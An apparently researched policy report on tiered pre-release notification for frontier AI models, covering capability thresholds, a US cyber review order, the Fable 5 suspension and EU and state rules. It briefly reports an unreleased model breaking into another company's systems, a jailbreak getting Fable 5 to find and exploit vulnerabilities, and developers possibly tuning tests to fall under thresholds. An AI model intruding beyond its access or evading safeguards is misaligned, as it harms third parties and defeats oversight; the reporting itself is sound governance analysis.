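# Tiered notification before release for frontier AI models: could developers certify or consult?

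## How a tiered notification system works

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Tiered notification is a proposed way for governments to oversee their release. The danger posed by a model's abilities determines what its developer must tell a regulator before release and how long it must then wait. The developer first sorts the model into a tier. It may declare a clearly safe model safe itself, but it must go to the regulator about a doubtful or dangerous one. No AI law works quite like this yet, though several contain parts of it.

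The system sorts models into tiers using capability categories, which are kinds of dangerous ability such as cyberattack or help with biological weapons. Each category has a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stricter duties begin. Before release, the developer tests its model in every category and compares the results with the thresholds. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, because too little effort makes a model seem less capable than it is.

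If the model falls well short of every threshold, the developer self-certifies by signing and filing a formal declaration that the model belongs in the lowest tier, then releases it. In a borderline case, where a result is too close to a threshold to place the model with confidence, the developer must consult the regulator about which tier the model belongs in or whether the release may go ahead. This starts a review clock, a fixed number of days in which the regulator has to respond. The rule also needs a default outcome that either allows or blocks the release if the regulator hasn't decided by the deadline. If the model is above a threshold, the developer files its full evidence and usually waits longer.

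Audits and penalties come after release, and without them the lowest tier would rely on developers' honesty. The regulator selects some of the self-certified models, demands their test records and perhaps reruns the tests. It checks for under-classification, which means that a developer has placed a model in a lower tier than its capabilities warrant, by error or on purpose. A developer caught doing this might pay a fine or lose the right to self-certify.

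### What silence means

Writers on AI policy use "notification", "clearance", "approval" and "licensing" loosely, sometimes for the same proposal. The useful way to distinguish them is by who has to act and what happens if the regulator does nothing.

| | Who must act | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer files; the regulator may step in | Release goes ahead, at once or after a set wait |
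| Clearance | The developer shows that the product meets a narrow test, such as likeness to one already on sale; the regulator must agree | The product stays off the market |
| Approval | The developer submits evidence of safety; the regulator must weigh all of it and say yes | The product stays off the market |
| Licensing | The regulator must license the company or the activity in advance | No licence, no business; a company that already holds one carries on within its terms |

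In a tiered notification system, the bottom tier is plain notification and the top tier can amount to approval. Whether the middle tier is closer to notification or approval depends on the default outcome. If developers must consult the regulator but can release the model by default after 30 days, the duty to consult is notification with a pause. If release is blocked by default, the same duty becomes an approval system, and a slow one if the regulator is short of staff.

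### Where the categories come from

Developers drew up the categories first, for their own use. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers, speeding up the development of stronger models.

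Here is one threshold from each of the three best-known developers, with a different category for each:

- Cyber, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025): a model is "Critical" when, with no human help, it finds and builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a bare statement of the goal.
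- Biology, from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026): a model "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Uplift" is help beyond what those people would have had without generative AI. The same threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- AI research, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. A doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, would also count.

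The frameworks already have something like tiers. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level above it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "Tracked" levels for harms that are significant but less than severe. It also sets alert thresholds, designed to trigger before a model reaches a critical level, which are the closest thing in these documents to a borderline zone. When a model triggers an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and may move the alert threshold if it is not very close.

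A regulator could not just copy the companies' thresholds, because they differ. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI has removed persuasion from its framework. The companies also use different baselines. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI considers help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. The same evidence could plausibly put a model over one company's threshold but not another's.

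Test scores alone do not determine a model's tier at any of the three developers. At OpenAI, an internal committee reviews the results and applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leaders can reject its recommendation. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This seems an honest account of the science, but it makes it harder to prove later that a developer put a model in the wrong tier.

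In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this vagueness by scoring the twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores suggest that an outsider would struggle to show that a company had breached its framework, but they are poor evidence of how safe any company's models are, because they rate documents rather than conduct, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

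OpenAI faced a borderline case in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Its earlier models had rated no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical. In the 25 days between, OpenAI had to act without knowing whether Astra was Critical. For a Critical model, the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified matching safeguards. In August, OpenAI tightened security, paused the Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and continued the rest. Whether that follows the framework depends on whether the new controls amount to a Critical standard, which OpenAI also judges.

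OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra. Under tiered notification, those 25 days would have been the consultation period, and the regulator would have had a say in the rating and a deadline for giving its view. Under the frameworks, companies largely choose whether to tell a government. Google DeepMind, for instance, "aims" to share information with the authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

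### Why laws count computation

Legislators have mostly started from something cruder. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that stands in for capability: 10^25 operations in the EU's rules, 10^26 in California's. (US Executive Order 14409, with its classified threshold of cyber ability, is an exception.)

A threshold based on training compute is attractive because compute is easy to measure. Developers can estimate roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, from the number of chips and the days they will run, and two engineers with the same logs should arrive at nearly the same figure. Capability can be measured only as training proceeds, and tests reveal only what the testers manage to elicit. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since people keep finding better ways to use a model. A model can therefore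 cross a capability threshold months after release without being retrained. If legislators write a particular test into a statute, it may be obsolete before the first filing.

But training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, and get much of the ability with a fraction of the computation. And a compute total does not distinguish a model that is good at virology from one that is good at contract law.

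Another possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed using it as the shared metric for limits on AI development. Perplexity is closer to a measure of ability than a count of operations is, but it is still a single number and would share the virology problem.

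The law already uses both compute and capability triggers. Compute helps determine which developers have duties, and the developers' own capability thresholds determine much of what those duties are. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. METR quotes both texts. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Tiered notification also needs a common set of thresholds, so that the same result leads to the same paperwork at every company.

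### One model, three ratings

Suppose a developer called Larkspur has finished a model called Heron. The names, the rule and the numbers in this example are all invented. The regulator has scaled the tests in each category so that the threshold is 50, and it treats scores from 40 to 60 as borderline because no test is exact. Heron scores 15 in automated AI research, 46 in biology and 78 in cyber. Larkspur files its notification on 1 March.

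For AI research, the developer files a certificate and does not have to wait. The certificate is a page or two long and includes a summary of the tests and the signature of a senior officer who is accountable for it.

Larkspur must consult the regulator about biology. It proposes the lower tier for Heron and attaches the full results, along with an account of how hard its testers tried. The regulator has 30 days to agree, move Heron to a higher tier, or ask for more tests, which pauses the 30-day period. If the regulator doesn't respond in time, Larkspur's proposal stands.

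For cyber, Larkspur hands over everything. This roughly matches what Google DeepMind says it might share with a government: the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the evaluations, and the plans for reducing the risk. The review period here is 90 days and the default is reversed, so Heron stays blocked unless Larkspur receives written approval.

If the regulator never responds, the biology question closes in Larkspur's favour on 31 March, and nobody outside the regulator can tell whether an official read the file and was satisfied or never opened it. Larkspur still can't release Heron, because the strictest category governs the release. The cyber deadline passes on 30 May, and the model remains blocked. If the drafters had also chosen release by default for the top tier, Heron would go on sale that day with a cyber score of 78, possibly without any official having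 looked at it.

If Larkspur trained Heron to refuse hacking requests, the model would not move down a tier, because the thresholds are based on what it could do if it didn't refuse. For this reason, OpenAI tests with a version of the model that rarely refuses. Refusals and monitoring matter at the next step, when the regulator decides whether the safeguards are good enough for approval.

Meanwhile, Larkspur's own engineers have been using Heron since before March. Using a model inside the company without releasing it is called internal deployment, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover it. Developers have begun to worry about that gap too. OpenAI halted some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and while Astra's rating was still unsettled.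 It announced this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), together with a plan to revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. A tiered rule could start its time limits at the first internal use, but this would require many more filings.

Suppose approval does come, but late, and in July Larkspur has an improved model, Heron 1.1. Does it have to file again? Google DeepMind faces a similar question internally, and does a full new assessment only if the update is materially more capable and the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models. Either approach would greatly reduce paperwork, but a model could then be released based on the assessment of an older one.

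In the autumn the regulator audits the AI research certificate. The evidence is mostly Larkspur's own records of how fast its research has been going. This is reasonable evidence, and Google DeepMind says it may use the same kind for its own thresholds, but an outsider will find it hard to check. California's law gives one real figure for what Larkspur might pay if its score of 15 should have been 55. The law sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. That fine is small compared with what a month's delay could cost a company with a model to sell.

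A system like this could fail in four ways. A developer might underrate its own model because a low score saves it weeks or months. If Heron 1.1 is cleared by comparison with Heron, the "predicate" in regulators' language, later versions could be cleared the same way until version 1.9 differs greatly from anything an official examined. A developer might also adjust the model or the tests to score 39 instead of 41. Finally, the regulator might not have enough people who could read Larkspur's biology file in 30 days while also reviewing every other developer's file.

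## The United States' voluntary review of new models

Developers in the United States can already ask the government whether an unreleased model crosses a capability threshold, roughly as Larkspur did with Heron's biology score. President Donald Trump created this option on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities. Yet within four weeks of the signing, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and asked OpenAI to hold back most of a launch.

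The government was already testing some models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, with the companies' agreement. Many other leading labs later joined, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, prompted a more formal process, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of what followed.

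### What the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, 60 days to build two things, one of which was a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed that threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

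The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, who would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", although people usually describe them as a period before public release. Public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit the time between the two releases. A developer that used every option could therefore wait much longer than a month to release a model to the public.

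The order requires the government to say which models are covered, but not to reach a verdict on any of them. It has no procedure for what happens if testers find something alarming on day 29, and no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that never gets an answer can't sue for one. Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, this is optional notification, and the release goes ahead if the government stays silent.

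Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all," because the NSA decides using a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. He seems right about the text, since nothing in section 3 limits the NSA to models whose developers have asked. But the order attaches no duties to the label. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should leave room for the 30 days.

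The narrow scope matters too. A model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside the order, however dangerous it was.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. (US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.) Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

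According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, a "jailbreak", and had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a group of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument.

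Anthropic defended its model, but the administration was also complaining about the company's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its dealings with the government had created a lack of trust. A system built on capability thresholds has no obvious place for complaints about conduct. A regulator that distrusts a developer would need a separate rule for that, such as one that takes away the developer's right to self-certify.

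On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that listed organisations could use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) is based on that letter. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick's reasons included Anthropic's commitments to look for security problems proactively.

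By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that good, it's unclear how much of the 19 days was spent fixing a danger rather than repairing a relationship.

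Anthropic had consulted the government before releasing Fable 5. US officials were among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, but the directive still arrived three days after release. No regulator could promise never to reopen a case, and the Amazon report was new evidence of a sort. But there was no rule about how much new evidence would justify recalling a model, and developers gain much less from consulting the government if it can change its answer within a week.

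As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security" and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to help with the testing. Anthropic judges which models meet that description, at least initially, so the arrangement includes a small element of self-classification.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House's request

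Two weeks after the directive, the White House's cyber policy office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview opened on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

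OpenAI went along with the request, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, its announcement of the preview, that letting the government control early access should not become "the long-term default". It called the arrangement a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, below the Critical level for cyber. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. The government still asked for limits. Its classified benchmark was not due until August, so officials may have had no firm standard to apply and preferred to be careful. OpenAI gave them some grounds for caution by conceding that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

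CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The White House disputed this. An official said in a statement that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

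Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and calling the government's technical abilities "impressive". This is some evidence that the review did more than cause a delay. The evidence would be stronger if it included a list of the changes and came from someone who did not have to deal with the same officials over the next model.

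### The framework nobody published

A framework due by 1 August was supposed to end the improvising. In early July, negotiators were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). The administration met its deadline, a White House official confirmed on 3 August without giving details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether it stops developers from sharing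 models with foreign governments. This matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release and had worked on Fable 5.

The most important reported detail is that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO this anonymously, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nobody can check their account against the policy's text.

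There are reasons to exempt open models. They are less capable than the best American closed models, and many come from Chinese developers, who would be very unlikely to submit them to the NSA voluntarily. Delaying only American open models would mostly help their Chinese rivals.

From a safety point of view, though, the exemption seems backwards. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off on the day the directive arrived. Nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so review before release is the only kind that could work for such models. The Amazon episode also suggests that the gap in ability is not always wide. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was among the models that Anthropic found could reproduce the results. The exemption also conflicts with the idea of sorting models by capability, since two equally dangerous models would be treated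 differently depending on how their developers distributed them.

Smaller and open-source developers were also mostly absent when the White House previewed the framework to selected companies in August. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says.

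### Astra and the autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just rated Critical, was the first big release after the framework was ready. On 2 September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary, "But we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports his remarks and adds that the White House does not plan to publish the framework.

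The launch began the next day. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow "in the coming days", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber features for a small group of trusted testers. It had, on its own account, slowed the release to do more safety testing.

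Astra, the more dangerous model, was due to have a shorter limited launch than GPT-5.6. This may mean the system was working as intended, with the review done before the launch rather than during it. It may also reflect Astra's stronger safeguards or better relations with the government. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra makes seven points about the model's risks and protections but does not mention the government's review. Altman's remarks establish that a review took place, but not how long it lasted, what the testers found or whether the NSA designated the model as covered.

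At the end of September, OpenAI pulled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1, amid security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). When the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a decision like that was the company's alone unless someone involved says so.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

Some of the strongest criticism came from the right. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed, arguing that the administration's steps together create a licensing regime even though no single one does. In its view, the administration determines the standards, who gets early access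 and when the public can have a model, while the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to other developers. It also worries that a president could show favouritism by secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or by holding up a company while clearing a competitor in which he had invested.

The administration responds that the order forbids licensing and that all the testing and meetings are voluntary. Lutnick weakened that response when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). His remark is less contradictory than it looks, because Fable 5 was then under export controls, under which Commerce does have approval power.

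The White House has a fair point on the law. The order could not have created a mandatory licence without statutory authority, and it invokes none, as an article in Just Security argued. The article also predicted that the courts would stop any attempt to impose one. The lack of statutory authority may help explain why the pressure came as a polite request in one case and through export law in the other.

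Applying the first section's test, what happens if the government does nothing, gives mixed results. Altman said that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" of GPT-5.6. If officials had said nothing, the launch would presumably have gone ahead, whereas an approval or licensing system would have blocked it. Once the preview began, however, customers could not get access unless the government agreed. Anthropic was literally subject to licensing, at least for foreign users. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick told the company that "a license will no longer be required" for certain users.

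This is probably best described as an optional notification scheme, backed by a veto that the government could use under a different law. How far the veto explains OpenAI's cooperation can only be inferred. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose its best product with almost no warning, and that probably played some part.

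The two sides are closer on whether the government should be able to stop a release at all. The Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills in Congress would create some version of such a process. Others think the whole direction is a mistake. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory.

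### Certifying against a secret threshold

A developer that believes its new model is safely below the NSA's threshold could honestly certify which tests it ran, how hard its testers tried and what the model scored. It could add its own framework's rating, although GPT-5.6 shows that a model rated below Critical can still have a troubled launch. But it could not honestly certify that the model is not covered, because it knows neither the government's tests nor the score at which a model becomes covered. Such a declaration would be a guess about how the NSA would judge the model, and a regulator could hardly fine a company for guessing wrong.

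That removes the bottom tier of a tiered system, the tier meant to spare developers paperwork. Every developer with a strong cyber model has to ask officials whether it is covered, or guess. Asking is easy enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, which deal with these officials regularly and will gradually learn from the answers roughly which models are covered. A small company that never saw the framework may not realise that it has anything to ask about.

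Secrecy is useful here because a published cyber benchmark could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers hard, and developers could tune their models to score just below the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that export-control rules have handled the same problem for decades. The government published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes the same division for AI. Developers would use a public threshold based on computing power or capability to determine whether they face a review, and the review itself would use classified tests. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will need a review.

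De Mooy also wants fixed rules for the review period, since the GPT-5.6 episode left undefined when it starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. Under her proposal, release would be the default. Officials who wanted to restrict a model for longer would have to name a legal power and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority.

A public screen would bring self-certification back, because a developer could sign a statement that its model falls below the published line. The comparison with encryption is limited, though, because an engineer chooses a key's length before writing any code, whereas nobody knows how well a model can hack until someone has trained and tested it. A screen based on computing power avoids that difficulty but has the faults of compute thresholds. A screen based on capability would need a published test that any developer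 could run, with a pass mark low enough to allow for whatever the test misses, so some harmless models would also have to go through review.

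## Notification rules in the EU, China, South Korea and US states

Developers cannot see the NSA's threshold, but the EU, China, South Korea and California have public rules on who classifies an AI product and what the developer must file or publish. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Of these jurisdictions, only China makes a product wait for official review before launch, and that review mostly concerns what a chatbot might say rather than what a model could help someone do.

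| | Who classifies | What the developer files or publishes, and when | Can the regulator disagree? | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, largest models | The developer, by counting training compute | A notice within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will; under a voluntary code, a model report by release | Yes, at any time | Release goes ahead, with the stricter duties |
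| EU, systems for sensitive uses (from December 2027) | The developer, by intended use | A written assessment and a database entry, before release | Yes, usually after release | The developer's classification stands |
| South Korea | The operator, by area of use; it may ask the ministry | Nothing on classification, unless it asks | Yes | The operator's own judgement stands |
| China | The provider and officials, by whether the service is open to the public | Safety assessment and test materials before launch; a lighter registration for apps built on a filed model | Yes, before launch | The service stays off the market |
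| California | The developer, by compute and revenue | A published report by release | Only in court, afterwards | Release goes ahead |
| New York (from January 2027) | The developer, by compute and revenue | Much the same, plus ownership details | Only afterwards | Release goes ahead |

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" in an upper tier, for models with "systemic risk". It defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because they are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will.

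The notice can therefore come very early. The Commission explains its interpretation in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. It expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from the first section, decides to train Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its notice is due within two weeks, perhaps months before Heron can be tested.

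The notification to the Commission is very short. Under the guidelines, the developer should state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated that amount. The Commission therefore learns that a large model is coming, but almost nothing about what the model will be able to do.

An improved version probably does not need a new notice if it comes from the same training run. The guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large run as a single model, before and after release. Heron 1.1 would be in the upper tier because Heron is, and Larkspur would have to keep its risk assessment up to date instead of filing again. The Commission may therefore get no separate notice when later training makes a model much more dangerous.

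### Arguing a model out of the upper tier

A developer that thinks the presumption is wrong can argue in its notice that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. This is the nearest thing in EU law to consulting the regulator about a borderline case. The developer has the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, it should provide benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished, and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data.

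The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. Before rejecting them, it must show the developer a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this, and the developer's extra duties apply in the meantime, so a slow decision costs the developer money. This default seems better than either of the simple ones in the first section, because the stricter rules protect the public while the Commission decides and the developer can still release and sell its model. It works only because a developer can meet the upper tier's duties while selling the model. If the upper tier required approval before release, the same default would block the model.

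Safeguards don't count in the test, because the guidelines treat them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The guidelines judge a model against the most advanced models at the time of notification, and expressly say that this is not a fixed level. As the best models improve, it becomes easier to argue that a model of a given ability falls outside the tier. This makes some sense if the aim is to concentrate on the frontier, but much less for a capability threshold in biology, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous when a competitor has built a better one.

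The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its acceptance. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A developer can challenge such a designation only after six months and with new reasons. A developer that fails to make a required notification can be fined.

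### The model report at release

Developers give a fuller account of a model's dangers later, through the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a practical way to meet their duties under the Act, and those that don't sign must explain to the Commission's AI Office how they intend to comply.

A signatory sends the AI Office two main documents. One is its safety framework, the same kind of document as those in the first section. The other is a model report on the particular model, which describes the model, the risk assessments and the safeguards, and gives the developer's reasons for thinking that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators' reports go in as well, if there are any. (Signatories can do less for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.)

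The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not see the full case for a model's safety until three weeks after the public starts using it.

The Code doesn't require the AI Office to reply, and a developer doesn't need its agreement to release a model. If officials find the reasoning weak, they can ask for more information, test the model themselves, restrict its sale or fine the company. These are strong powers, but the Commission has to decide to use them. The arrangement is therefore notification, as the first section defines it, however dangerous the model.

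The Code requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, while the Act's notification rule uses only compute. Each developer sets its own tiers, which determine what safeguards it must apply. The tiers don't affect when it can release a model, because no model is subject to a waiting period.

### Declaring a system "not high-risk"

The AI Act has a second classification rule, which sorts AI systems, rather than the models inside them, by use. Annex III lists sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A system intended for one of the listed uses is normally "high-risk", which brings heavy duties on data, documentation and human oversight.

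The developer can declare itself an exception. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
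- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that scores job applicants could not be exempt from that classification, though software that converts their applications into a standard format probably could.

The developer must document its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks for it. It doesn't have to consult anyone first, and the Act has no special procedure for doing so. This is almost pure self-certification, without the consultation tier meant for doubtful cases.

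National authorities check a developer's classification later. Under *Article 80*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, they must evaluate a system if they have sufficient reason to think that its developer has misclassified it. If they find that it is high-risk, they must order the developer to make it comply by a set date. A developer pays a fine if it misses that date or if it misclassified the system to escape the rules. One that made an honest mistake and corrects it on time pays no fine under this procedure. This encourages developers to cooperate, but a developer with a plausible excuse risks little by choosing the lower category, because an authority would have to prove intent.

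In July 2026 the EU amended these rules through a simplification law, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would have ended registration for systems that developers had declared not high-risk, according to Coruzant's *EU AI Act News*. The final law kept it, on the ground that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But on the registration form, developers no longer have to list the member states where the system is on sale or briefly explain why it isn't high-risk.

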